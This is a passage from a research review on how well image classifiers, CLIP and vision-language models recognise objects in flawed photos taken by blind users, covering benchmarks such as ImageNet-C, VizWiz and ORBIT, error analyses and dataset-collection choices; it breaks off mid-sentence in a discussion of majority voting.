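Collecting real flawed photos is slow, so researchers often make their own. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which has been the usual test. They took ImageNet's validation photos and ran them through 15 programs, each at five levels of severity. The programs fall into four families:

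- **Noise**, such as the speckle of a photo taken in low light.
- **Blur**, from poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera or a camera that moves towards the object.
- **Weather**, which covers snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital** effects, such as low contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression.

ImageNet-C doesn't include poor framing, rotation or obstruction. Poor framing is the most common flaw in blind users' photos, and rotation and obstruction reduce the 100 classifiers' accuracy the most.

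The test photos from blind users include blur and excess brightness, so Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari could compare these real flaws with the artificial ones in ImageNet-C. They used the 90 models for which they had ImageNet-C scores. For bright photos, a gain of ten points on ImageNet-C came with a gain of 6.9 points on blind users' photos. The corresponding gain was 4.2 points for blur and 5.6 points for all flaws together.

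A slope of 0.56 doesn't by itself make ImageNet-C a bad predictor, because scores on one test may simply be more spread out than on the other. Individual models are better evidence:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Flawed VizWiz photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 39.6% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 56.7% | 34.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AutoAugment | 84.3% | 54.7% | 39.1% |
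| EfficientNet-B7 with RandAugment | 84.7% | 63.1% | 38.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AutoAugment and AdvProp | 85.1% | 62.0% | 44.7% |

DeepAugment, AugMix, AutoAugment and RandAugment all alter the training images. DeepAugment and AugMix together raised ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-C by 17.1 points but lowered its score on real flawed photos by 3 points. RandAugment beat AutoAugment by 8.4 points on ImageNet-C, but the two scored the same on the real photos. AdvProp improved both scores. The EfficientNet with the highest ImageNet-C score was the worst of the three for blind users.

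Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari suspect that methods like these are tuned too closely to ImageNet-C's particular effects. Taori and colleagues had found a similar problem on ImageNetV2, where effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness to the new photos (0.24, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Models trained on artificially blurred or brightened images did not do noticeably better on new sets of real photos.

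The average scores can make ImageNet-C look more realistic than it is. Models were only 9.5 points more accurate on it than on blind users' flawed photos, but this gap is small because two larger differences partly cancel. ImageNet-C starts from easier web photos but degrades them more severely. For example, models were 31.6 points less accurate on blind users' clean photos than on ordinary ImageNet photos, and blur lowered accuracy by another 6.0 points, for a total of about 38. Models were only 12 points more accurate on ImageNet-C's blurred images than on blind users' blurred photos, so the artificial blur must have lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, about four times as much as the real blur did.

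Jeon and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because in their tests a method that helped with one distribution shift tended to help with others. But most of their shifts changed how often certain attributes occurred or went together in the training data, for example by making every square in the training set red. A method that handles such shifts may not help with a photo taken with a thumb over the lens.

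Another problem with ImageNet-C is that newer models may score well only because they were trained on similar images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found images much like its blurred, noisy and compressed ones in LAION-400M, a training set for CLIP. They replaced the old distortions with six stranger ones, including mosaics made of other pictures and stickers pasted over the object. On these, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers. The new test better measures how models handle unfamiliar distortions, but its images are even less like the photos blind people take with their phones.

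CLIP does much worse on degraded images, even though it has been trained on some. *BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the zero-shot accuracy of a ViT-B/16 version fell from 67.7% on ordinary ImageNet photos to 24.5% at ImageNet-C's highest severity. Even the mildest level of most effects caused a noticeable drop. Rewording the text prompts to suit the degraded images made little difference.

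### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

The 100 classifiers all learned from ImageNet's labels, and zero-shot CLIP was not among them. CLIP does much better than such classifiers on several shifted test sets, but whether that advantage should extend to blind users' photos depends on where it comes from.

Near-copies of test images in CLIP's training data explain little of its lead over ImageNet classifiers. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed every training image that was more similar to a test image than anything in ImageNet's own training set, then trained CLIP again. Accuracy on ObjectNet fell only from 43.99% to 43.73% after about 266,000 images were removed. For a set of sketches, they removed 8.3 million images and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly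 14% expected of an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet score.

Their training set still contained millions of other drawings, though. A second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), compared a CLIP model trained on 57 million images filtered to contain only photos and realistic pictures with one trained on 57 million unfiltered images. On drawings, paintings and similar images, the first model got 22.0% right and the second 40.7%. On photos, including ObjectNet, they were nearly equal, at 36.9% and 37.6%. CLIP therefore recognises drawings largely because its training data includes them.

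If the same holds for flawed photos, how well CLIP recognises a half-visible, tilted carton will depend on its training data. People rarely post such photos, and those who do are unlikely to caption them "carton". This is only an analogy, since nobody has compared CLIP models trained with and without badly taken photos. The method would transfer easily enough, because it needs a classifier to sort the training images, and the quality labels on VizWiz photos could be used to train one.

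Varied training data helps even when it lacks the kind of image being tested. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of images. A model trained almost only on photos recognised 19.5% of sketches. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. A model that had also trained on sketches of the tested categories reached 44.3%. If the same pattern holds for blind users' photos, varied web data would help CLIP somewhat, and training on those photos would help considerably more.

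The amount of data seems to matter less than its variety. When Taori and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on as little as 1/32 of the usual photos, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. One model they tested, trained on 300 million photos, still did slightly worse than the trend.

*CLIMP* (2026) argues for changing the network's design instead. It replaces CLIP's vision transformer with Mamba, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence, and trains on about 12 million image-text pairs. Its best version averaged 35.2% accuracy across five variants of ImageNet, 2.0 points above the best transformer in the comparison. That gain is more relevant than the result on one of the five, ImageNet-O, where it also beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data. ImageNet-O consists of images from outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories, chosen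 because they fool classifiers, so it is a poor guide to how well a model names ordinary objects. VOLO's result on blind users' photos is better evidence that design matters, although its larger input images may partly explain that result.

CLIP's advantage also depends on what is unusual about a photo. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on validation photos that annotators had labelled with ten factors. Relative to their overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better than the ImageNet models on six factors, including unusual colours, textures and sizes. They did worse on objects in an unusual pose and objects only partly in view. Both are common in blind users' photos, so a CLIP model that beats an ImageNet classifier on drawings and odd colours could easily lose that lead on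 a sideways carton with one end out of view.

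## Do newer vision-language models still show the gap?

GPT-4.1, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in April 2025, correctly identified the product in 98.5% of blind users' clear photos of packaged goods but in only 74.9% of their flawed ones. Garg and colleagues found this when they tested four models after surveying 86 blind and low-vision people. They believe theirs is the first systematic study of how photo quality affects how well such models recognise products.

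The test has no web photos, so the 24-percentage-point difference measures only the effect of flaws in the photos, not the whole accuracy gap. Nobody seems to have published scores for any of these models on both web photos and blind users' photos with the same labels.

### How the product test works

CLIP picks a label from a list, but a vision-language model can write its own description. Garg and colleagues had the models write captions because the people they surveyed wanted details such as a food's brand and flavour.

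They started with 23,431 VizWiz photos that crowd workers had already captioned and checked for flaws, with five workers per photo. They kept the 14,398 photos that contained text and that at least three workers could describe. A photo went into the clear group if at least four workers saw no flaws and no more than one worker reported any given flaw. It went into the flawed group if at least four workers reported a flaw.

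Four researchers then reviewed both groups by hand and removed photos that showed no product, more than one product, or items that are hard to identify with certainty, such as clothing, books and banknotes. For each remaining photo, they recorded the product, brand and variety (for example, kidney beans, Great Value and light red). A second researcher checked every entry, and the team dropped any photo it could not agree on. This left 729 clear photos and 1,130 flawed ones.

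Each model captioned every photo from the same prompt. The researchers graded all 7,436 captions without knowing which model had written them or which flaws the workers had reported. A caption counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right and contained no serious error. They accepted "soda" for "soft drink", but not "grilled chicken" for fried chicken. In a trial on 200 captions, agreement between the graders was 0.859, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

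Marking by hand is slow, but the automatic alternatives are poor. The usual caption scores measure how closely the wording matches a reference caption, so "Diet Coke" can score well when the can is Coke Zero. Models are also unreliable markers. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in good answers to questions that a blind person might ask about a video, then asked seven models which of 12 kinds of error each answer contained. The best, GPT-5.4, was right 52.6% of the time, even though it was allowed to name two kinds per answer. It was especially bad at noticing when an answer left out something important, the error that Garg and colleagues' respondents met most often.

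### What the flaws cost each model

The table shows the share of captions that were fully correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash is from Google, Llama 3.2 90B is from Meta, and Molmo 72B is from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group.

| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
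| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Poor framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and poor framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Poor framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur, poor framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

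The other 87 flawed photos had obstruction, bad light or a rarer combination of flaws.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini were each 24 percentage points less accurate on flawed photos than on clear ones, while Llama was 42 points less accurate and Molmo 51. GPT-4.1 got 1.5% of the clear photos wrong and 25.1% of the flawed ones. About 60% of the flawed photos had more than one flaw, and GPT-4.1 got 30.6% of those wrong.

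Anyone can download Llama and Molmo, so a blind person could run either one without sending photos to a company. This matters because many survey respondents worried about what happens to their data. For now, that privacy would mean much lower accuracy. Garg and colleagues ran compressed versions of both models to fit their hardware, though they expect this made little difference.

Curved labels and text panels, such as the small print on the back of a box, can make products harder to identify, but they don't seem to explain the lower accuracy on flawed photos. The researchers recorded both features. Curved labels were more common among the clear photos. Text panels were more common among the flawed ones, but GPT-4.1 did about as well on flawed photos with a text panel but no curved label (74.0%) as on those with neither feature (73.9%). Some other difference between the products could still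 matter, such as how well known the brands are.

Many of the errors look like guesses from partial evidence. One photo shows a 12-pack of Sprite Zero with most of the brand name out of the frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models said Pepsi. Another photo shows a blurred can of kidney beans. Gemini described it in detail as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, with a picture of strawberries on the label.

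Very small changes to a photo could decide the result. All four models failed on a blurred, sideways box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, when half of the "M" was out of the frame. Three of them got it right in a nearly identical photo with the whole "M" in view.

The prompt told the models to avoid vague language, which may have encouraged guessing. A cautious caption such as "a 12-pack of a zero-sugar drink, brand not visible" would also have been marked incorrect because it didn't name the brand. The 25.1% therefore includes incomplete captions as well as false ones, and an incomplete caption is much less dangerous to someone about to take a medicine.

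### From odds to percentage points

Garg and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression for each model, the method the CLIP study used to separate the effects of different flaws. They report that blur lowers GPT-4.1's odds of a correct caption by about 94%. The share of products it recognises falls much less, and it still recognises nearly four in five blurred products.

Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. For GPT-4.1, the regression gives

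$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{z}, \qquad z = 4.11 - 2.78B - 2.50F - 2.01R + 2.04BF + 0.96BR + 1.65FR - 0.93BFR$$

where $B$, $F$ and $R$ are each 1 if the photo has blur, poor framing or rotation and 0 if it does not. With no flaws, $z$ is 4.11. The odds are then about 61 to 1, which is an accuracy of 98%. With blur alone, $z$ is 4.11 − 2.78, or about 1.32, so the odds are 3.8 to 1 and the accuracy is 79%. The odds have fallen by 94% because 3.8 is about 6% of 61. Accuracy has fallen by 19 points.

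Comparing changes in odds can also make a weak model seem more robust than it is. Blur lowers Llama's accuracy from 86% to 48%, a loss of 37 points and almost twice GPT-4.1's loss, yet it lowers Llama's odds of being correct by 84%, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1.

The last four terms apply only to photos with more than one flaw. For a photo that is both blurred and badly framed, $z$ is 4.11 − 2.78 − 2.50 + 2.04 = 0.87, and the accuracy is 70%. Without the 2.04, $z$ would be −1.17 and the accuracy 24%. The two flaws together therefore lower $z$, which is on the log-odds scale, by far less than the sum of their separate effects.

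The pattern is weaker in percentage points, and in one case it reverses. The next table compares GPT-4.1's loss on photos with several flaws to the sum of its losses from each flaw alone.

| Flaws | Accuracy | Loss | Separate losses added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 79% | 19 points | |
| Poor framing | 83% | 15 points | |
| Rotation | 89% | 9 points | |
| Blur and poor framing | 70% | 28 points | 34 points |
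| Poor framing and rotation | 78% | 21 points | 24 points |
| Blur and rotation | 57% | 42 points | 29 points |
| All three | 63% | 35 points | 44 points |

The two scales give different results because 98% is close to the maximum. Lowering $z$ by 2.78 takes GPT-4.1 from 98% to 79%, but lowering it by another 2.78 would take it from 79% to 19%. So if flaws add up in $z$, a second flaw of the same size should reduce the percentage much more than the first.

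The 57% accuracy for photos with both blur and rotation may be due to chance. It is based on about 75 photos, so it could be off by 11 points either way, and oddly, the model did better on photos that also had poor framing. The regression can't correct for chance variation because it has one coefficient for each combination of flaws, so its predictions reproduce the observed accuracies. These predictions differ slightly from the first table because the regression counts a flaw as present when two workers reported it.

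### What the 24-point loss leaves out

Garg and colleagues compared photos at the two ends of the quality range and left out those in between. Of the 14,398 photos that contained text and that workers could describe, 6,367 were neither clear enough for one group nor flawed enough for the other. Such a photo might have two or three votes for blur. A model probably loses less on these photos than on the flawed group, so 24 points probably overstates the loss from an ordinary, slightly bad photo.

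The dataset also leaves out the worst photos, which makes the models look better. The researchers first removed every photo that most workers couldn't recognise. When they later recorded product details, the flawed group shrank from 1,696 photos to 1,130, mostly because they couldn't tell exactly what the product was, while the clear group lost none. If GPT-4.1 had failed on all 566 dropped photos, its accuracy on flawed photos would have been 50%. Those failures wouldn't be the model's fault, since sighted people couldn't name the products either, but the person who took the photo would still have no answer.

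The marking was also much stricter than in a classification test. Captioning a can of beans as "a can of Great Value soup" was an error, but it would be correct in a test where the labels are "can", "bottle" and "box". Image flaws make fine print unreadable long before they hide the shape of a can, so they should reduce accuracy more when a model has to read the variety than when it has to name the type of object.

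GPT-4.1 identified 98.5% of the products in the clear photos, so unfamiliar content can account for at most 1.5 points of error on such photos. ImageNet classifiers, by contrast, were 31.6 points less accurate on blind users' clean photos than on ImageNet. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, and packaged goods are easier in one respect because the product's name is printed on the front. Most of the brands were American, and the models would probably do worse on products from countries where packaging isn't in English. The test also had no assistive objects such as white canes, which Massiceti and colleagues included when they measured CLIP's 15-point gap, so the two results can't be compared directly.

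### Vision-language models on VizWiz-Classification

VizWiz-Classification is closer to the CLIP test, because a model has to choose one of 200 categories. Zuo and colleagues built a combined system around the classifier VOLO for the 2024 competition. It raised accuracy from VOLO's 57.1% to 66.6%, or 67.7% with one more classifier in the final vote.

The combined system improved about as much on clean photos (9.1 points) as on flawed ones (9.5 points), so the gap between them shrank only slightly, from 8.0 points to 7.6.

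In *Multi-Perspective LVLM Prompting for Robust Zero-Shot Image Classification*, Choi, Lee and colleagues describe a later entry that used two vision-language models from early 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. A model first described the photo in keywords. CLIP's text encoder then found the 20 category names closest to those keywords, and the vision-language model chose one. The researchers used three prompts, asking the model about the objects, about what the photographer had meant to show, and to weigh its two earlier answers. They combined the answers from the different models and prompts by voting.

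| System | Clean | Blur | Poor framing | Rotation | Average of six flaws | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOLO alone | 59.7% | 56.9% | 54.7% | 49.6% | 51.7% | 57.1% |
| Zuo and colleagues, without the added classifier | 68.8% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 58.4% | 61.2% | 66.6% |
| Choi and colleagues, best single model | 65.7% | 60.5% | 61.1% | 56.8% | 60.4% | 63.5% |
| Choi and colleagues, all models and prompts | 70.2% | 64.6% | 65.9% | 61.8% | 65.7% | 67.7% |

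The best single model was Qwen2.5-VL with the prompt about the photographer's intention. The prompts differed by only about a point, though, so this is weak evidence that prompting about intention helps.

The gap between the score for clean photos and the average for flawed ones is 4.5 points in the newer full system, compared with 7.6 in Zuo and colleagues' system. The smaller gap is weak evidence of progress on flaws, because the average gives each of the six flaws equal weight and some are very rare. Choi and colleagues tested only part of the dataset, and their percentages fit a set of 2,000 photos with just 42 obstructed ones and 88 dark ones. In a set like that, one more correct answer on an obstructed photo would raise the obstruction score by 2.4 points and the average by 0.4.

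The newer system shows no clear improvement on the common flaws. Its accuracy was 5.6 points lower on blurred photos than on clean ones, compared with a drop of 3.8 points for Zuo and colleagues' system. On badly framed photos, the newer system's accuracy dropped 4.3 points and the older system's dropped 4.8. Both systems had their largest drops on rotated photos, at 8.4 points for the newer system and 10.4 for the older one.

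InternVL3's average score on flawed photos hides large differences between types of flaw. By itself, the model scored 64.5% on clean photos and averaged 63.6% on flawed ones, but it got 72.7% of the dark photos right and only 53.5% of the rotated ones. The result for dark photos comes from 88 photos, and the result for rotated photos comes from about 300.

Zuo and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the label. Accuracy was 60.7% when LLaVA chose it from the photo, and 63.2% when the language model Kimi chose it from a written description alone. They suggest that turning the picture into text removes some of the noise. But a different vision-language model, Qwen-VL-Plus, wrote the descriptions, and it may have been better than LLaVA at recognizing what was in the photos. Both scores appear to come from the smaller set of photos that Choi and colleagues used, so the table leaves them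 out.

Blur lowered these systems' scores by 3 to 6 points, but it lowered GPT-4.1's by about 20 in the product test. The two findings are compatible because VizWiz-Classification only requires a model to name the kind of object, while the product test also requires words that blur makes unreadable. The product test's groups were also more extreme, because a flaw counted only if at least four workers reported it, compared with two in VizWiz-Classification.

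Choi and colleagues didn't test their system on web photos either, so it remains unclear whether newer vision-language models have a smaller accuracy gap than CLIP.

### Errors in everyday use

Tests with selected photos can't measure how often a user gets a wrong answer at home. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) came closer in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* by giving 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For two weeks the participants photographed whatever they needed to know about and could ask follow-up questions after hearing a description. They recorded 551 uses in a diary.

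The researchers rated the descriptions' accuracy at 2.9 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.96 in their earlier diary study of an app with an older captioning model. The two studies had different participants and photos, but an increase that large almost certainly reflects better models.

Answers to the participants' own questions were much less reliable. The model answered 22.2% of the 626 questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. For questions about text or graphics, 34.6% of the responses contained something false. The errors were often small and plausible, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg or the wrong cooking time. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average.

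A description can be accurate but leave out what the user wants to know. "A white bottle of tablets with a printed label" is a good description, but the user may need the dose, which is in the smallest print. This also helps explain why strict marking in the product test produced so many errors on photos the models could describe in general terms. The diary study's error rates don't isolate the effect of photo flaws, since a hard question about a sharp photo can also lead to a wrong answer. All 20 participants were experienced with such apps, and beginners may take worse photos.

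Respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey reported similar problems. They rated how often they met five kinds of error, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Accurate captions that left out critical information were the most common, with an average rating of 3.82, and entirely made-up captions were the least common, at 2.66. One respondent wanted to know the colour of a lipstick but heard everything on the packaging except the colour name.

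Users can catch some errors by touch. When one tool identified canned green beans as spark plugs, a person holding the can would not believe it. But touch doesn't help when an app identifies canned pears as peaches, an error reported by a respondent whose husband is very allergic to peaches. Another respondent heard the wrong names for medicines. One person began to suspect a mistake only because a prescription was taking too long to finish, and called the pharmacy.

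More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never check a product caption with a sighted person. One likely reason is the extra effort, since nearly half already needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted, and most needed two or three photos. Privacy is another likely reason. About 56% said they would mostly or always use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, and someone who uses an app to avoid showing a pregnancy test to a stranger is unlikely to ask a stranger to confirm the result.

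Blind users can't reliably catch a model's mistakes on their own either. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment by Hong and Kacorri in which blind participants used a prototype to identify common foods and noticed only about half of its mistakes, even when they could try again.

Respondents sometimes take risk into account. When safety mattered most, 53.5% leaned towards human help. But 39 of the 86 said they would mostly or always use only AI to read a medication label, a use that several of the tools carry warnings against.

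### Ways to reduce the errors

Garg and colleagues suggest training models on clear product photos with artificially added blur, bad framing or rotation. This may not help with real photos, because several methods that helped ImageNet classifiers handle artificial flaws made no difference on real ones or made results worse. Garg and colleagues recommend also testing any such training on real photos from blind people. Molmo's training already divides images into overlapping crops, which they would have expected to help with poor framing, but Molmo got only half of the badly framed photos right.

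They also suggest repairing the photo before captioning it, for instance by having an image generator fill in the part outside the frame. This might restore the outline of a familiar box, but the generator has no more evidence than the captioning model about whether the missing word is Sprite or Pepsi, and a convincing repair could make a wrong guess look certain. Garg and colleagues propose generating several versions, which would help if the app treated differences between them as a sign that the answer is uncertain.

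A model could also decline to answer. Telling it to do so in the prompt works only moderately well. The researchers cite an accuracy of 78% for the best such prompt on questions about similarly poor photos. They prefer partial abstention, in which the model reports the details it can identify confidently and lists the ones it can't. For the Sprite photo, it would report a 12-pack of a zero-sugar drink and add that the brand isn't visible. The user could then move the phone and try again, and would be less likely to buy or drink the wrong thing. Garg and colleagues did not test any of these remedies.

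### Tests of more recent models

The most recent recognition test with material from blind people, *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses video. It includes 530 videos that blind and low-vision people posted on YouTube, Bilibili and Douyin, and 231 that trained annotators staged. The models answered questions about objects and surroundings, using only what the video had shown up to that point. GPT-5 scored 62.9, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.8 and GPT-4o 56.6, apparently out of 100. None of the downloadable models, most of which were small, scored above 39.5.

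GPT-5 scores only 6.3 points higher than GPT-4o on VIABench, and part of that lead could come from the marking, because GPT-5 marked the answers, including its own. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 preferred its own answer to the reference answer in 94.2% of pairs. The bias may be weaker in VIABench, where the marker compares each answer with a reference instead of choosing between two, but such a small lead is hard to trust when the leading model is also the marker.

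VIABench also tests whether a model warns the user, unprompted, when the camera is covered or the picture is otherwise abnormal. The score depends on both the timing and the content of the warning. For a covered camera, GPT-5 scored 25.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.1. For other abnormal pictures, they scored 42.9 and 63.6. A blind user therefore can't count on either model to say, without being asked, that a picture is unusable.

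The benchmark has no matching videos from sighted people, so it can't be used to measure an accuracy gap. Its real videos are also ones that someone chose to post, as with web photos, so they may be better than what the same people film when looking for their keys.

Gurari and colleagues are listed as organisers of a VizWiz workshop in June 2026, but neither that listing nor the one for 2025 includes challenge results. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as markers in May 2026, but there don't seem to be any published scores for how well these models recognise objects in blind users' photos.

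All the figures for vision-language models here describe systems from 2025 or earlier. The 24-point loss was measured on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may well have reduced it. Improvement should be possible, since the researchers were able to name the product, brand and variety in every photo. But unlike the models, they could read the crowd workers' captions, search online for pictures of the packaging and ask a colleague.

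## How should test photos be collected and labelled?

Most of the figures so far come from two collections, VizWiz and ORBIT, and depend partly on how researchers gathered, filtered and labelled the photos. Anyone who builds a new test faces the same choices.

### Real requests or objects filmed on instruction

VizWiz photos come from people who wanted to know something at that moment, so the objects and flaws occur about as often as they did in real use. But the sample is incomplete. Gurari and colleagues report that 48,169 of the 72,205 questions came from users who agreed to share them anonymously. The missing third may well include more photos of letters and medicines.

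Most of the photos also date from the first half of the 2010s, soon after the app's release. Since then, phone cameras have become better at taking photos in dim light and during movement, and packaging has changed. The 200 categories in VizWiz-Classification include older devices such as the iPod, the cassette player and the modem.

Another drawback is that nobody knows for certain what the photos show, because the photographers were asking about them and the people who answered had only the photos to go on.

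ORBIT avoids this problem because the person filming already knew the object. As Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *ORBIT*, describe, each participant chose some belongings, typed a name for each into an iPhone app, and filmed them according to instructions. For a Clean video, the steps were:

1. Put the object on a clear surface and keep one hand beside it as a guide.
2. With the other hand, hold the phone as close to the object as possible and start recording.
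3. Slowly draw the phone back to the body at shoulder height.
4. Turn the object to show another side, and repeat.

For the Clutter videos, the first group of participants arranged a scene with at least five other objects. The second group filmed the object where they normally kept it, which was less work and more realistic.

This method gives even badly blurred frames a reliable label, and it added white canes and Braille displays, which web datasets lack. But a person who knows that the object is a hairbrush also knows where it is and which way up it goes, while someone with an unknown tin doesn't know which side the label is on. ORBIT also has few tins. Its largest object groups include remote controls, keys, wallets and canes, while VizWiz contains a lot of packaged food.

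People may film more carefully for a study, especially if someone is watching. *Disability-first Dataset Creation* (Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot in which researchers visited eight participants at home. The researchers saw no blurred or badly lit objects in those videos, which they suggest may be due to good cameras or the researcher's presence. When participants later filmed alone, annotators marked 33% of the Clean frames as blurred.

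Neither collection represents blind people worldwide. ORBIT's participants lived mainly in the UK, Canada, the United States and Australia, needed a fairly recent iPhone, and mostly heard about the project through charities for blind people. Theodorou and colleagues were surprised that the first group seemed to be older and already at ease with AI apps. ORBIT's object names and the captions for the VizWiz photos are in English. *The ORBIT (Object Recognition for Blind Image Training)-India Dataset* (2024) adds 105,243 images of 76 objects, but from only 12 people. That number shows how small the effort outside richer countries has been, given that 90% of blind people live in the Global South, according to the same page.

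A new test could combine the two methods. Volunteers would use their normal app for a few weeks and save every photo, including the failures. Afterwards, they or a sighted helper, with each object in hand, would record what it was. The test would then have both real requests and reliable labels. It would need volunteers in several countries and a limit on how many photos one person can contribute. One person in ORBIT's test group supplied roughly ten times as many Clutter videos per object as the others, which skews any average over videos.

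### What the filters remove

VizWiz-Classification started with 39,189 photos and ended with 8,900. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari chose the categories first:

- A program searched the photos' captions for the names of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and found 505 of them.
- Of these, 250 appeared in the captions of more than seven photos.
- The researchers removed 58 that were ambiguous or needed expertise, such as "boxer" and the breeds of dog.
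- They added back 23 clear but rarer ones, such as "piggy bank".

That makes 215 categories, although the paper gives the total as 218. The researchers then kept a photo only if a chosen category appeared in at least two of its five captions, which left 15,567 photos. Crowd workers checked which categories each photo showed, and the researchers dropped categories with fewer than four photos. This left 200 categories and 8,900 photos.

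The caption filter removes photos that people couldn't describe, which makes the accuracy gap look smaller than it is in actual use. A photo needs two captions naming an object to pass, so it fails if at least four of its five captioners called it too poor to recognise. That alone excludes about 5% of the original photos, or roughly 2,100.

The next table shows the effect by comparing the flaws in the full collection with those that remain in the 7,147 VizWiz-Classification photos that have quality labels.

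| Flaw | All VizWiz photos | VizWiz-Classification | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | 3.6% | 2.4% | −34% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | 4.0% | −28% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | 4.5% | −16% |
| Blur | 41.0% | 35.4% | −14% |
| Rotation | 17.5% | 15.6% | −11% |
| Poor framing | 55.6% | 52.5% | −6% |

Obstruction and darkness fell the most, and they were the flaws that most often made photos unrecognisable to sighted workers. The filter probably also removed the worst cases of each flaw.

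Matching the captions to ImageNet's names has two more effects in the same direction. First, it leaves out objects that ImageNet doesn't cover. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari's full list of labels has no white cane, Braille display or other assistive object. Second, it favours photos that ordinary people captioned with ImageNet's own word, and CLIP is more likely to succeed when the label is the usual name for a thing.

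The last step removed 6,667 photos, 43% of those that had passed the caption filter. Dropping rare categories accounts for at most 54 of these, because no more than 18 categories were dropped, each with three photos or fewer. For nearly all the others, the workers must not have agreed that any of the 200 categories was present. Some were probably false matches, such as a caption about an orange lid that the program matched to the fruit, and removing those does no harm. Others may have been photos in which the object was hard to make out, and removing those makes the test easier. The paper doesn't report how many were of each kind.

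Word matching could instead widen the gap for some labels, such as "lion", "tiger" and "polar bear". A lion in a photo taken at home is more likely to be a toy or a picture than an animal, and a classifier trained on wildlife photos could fail on it even if the photo is perfect. There are probably too few such photos to affect the average much.

ORBIT's filters also removed difficult material. The main dataset excludes 20 of the 97 contributors because none of their objects had the minimum set of videos. The other 77 are listed as 67 "users" because Massiceti and colleagues merged those who had filmed very few objects. Researchers watched every video and rejected any in which the object never appeared. They also asked people to retake some very dark ones, which may be one reason why only 4% of the Clean frames have poor light.

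The main dataset also leaves out 504 videos because they were hard to use. In these, participants filmed by sweeping the phone from right to left, as someone might when looking for their keys. In an early test by Theodorou and colleagues, a model was right on 27.2% of frames from these videos, compared with 46.3% when the person drew the phone straight back. The object was out of view for much of each sweep, so many of the errors came from frames that didn't show it. But without these videos, a test built on the dataset can't measure how well an app would work for someone searching for an object.

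It is safer to draw photos at random before anyone looks at their content, label all of them, and only then decide which ones a particular score will cover. The test's makers can still report accuracy on the recognisable photos with listed labels, along with how many photos that leaves out.

### How many labels a photo needs

A photo of a table lamp usually also shows a lampshade, so a test that accepts only one of those labels will mark some correct answers wrong.

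In VizWiz-Classification, 5,731 photos have one label, 2,186 have two, 727 have three, 204 have four and 52 have five. So 3,169 photos, or 36%, have more than one. Suppose a perfect model named one of the listed objects at random, and the test had recorded only one of them, also at random. Its expected accuracy would be

$$\frac{5731 + 2186/2 + 727/3 + 204/4 + 52/5}{8900} \approx 80\%$$

A model that made no mistakes could therefore lose up to 20 percentage points on a test with only one label per photo. A real model would lose less, because models and annotators both tend to pick the most prominent object.

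To find every label that applied to a photo, Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari showed workers the photo with ten suggested categories and nouns, most of them taken from its captions. Workers ticked everything visible and said whether the photo showed any other objects. Only 38 of 100 applicants passed a test on five difficult photos, and 31 of those remained after a trial on 1,000 photos. Three workers then labelled each remaining photo, and a category counted if at least two of them ticked it. If two workers reported other objects, the researchers looked at the photo themselves.

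A majority vote works well on easy photos and poorly on hard ones. If each worker is right about a category with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

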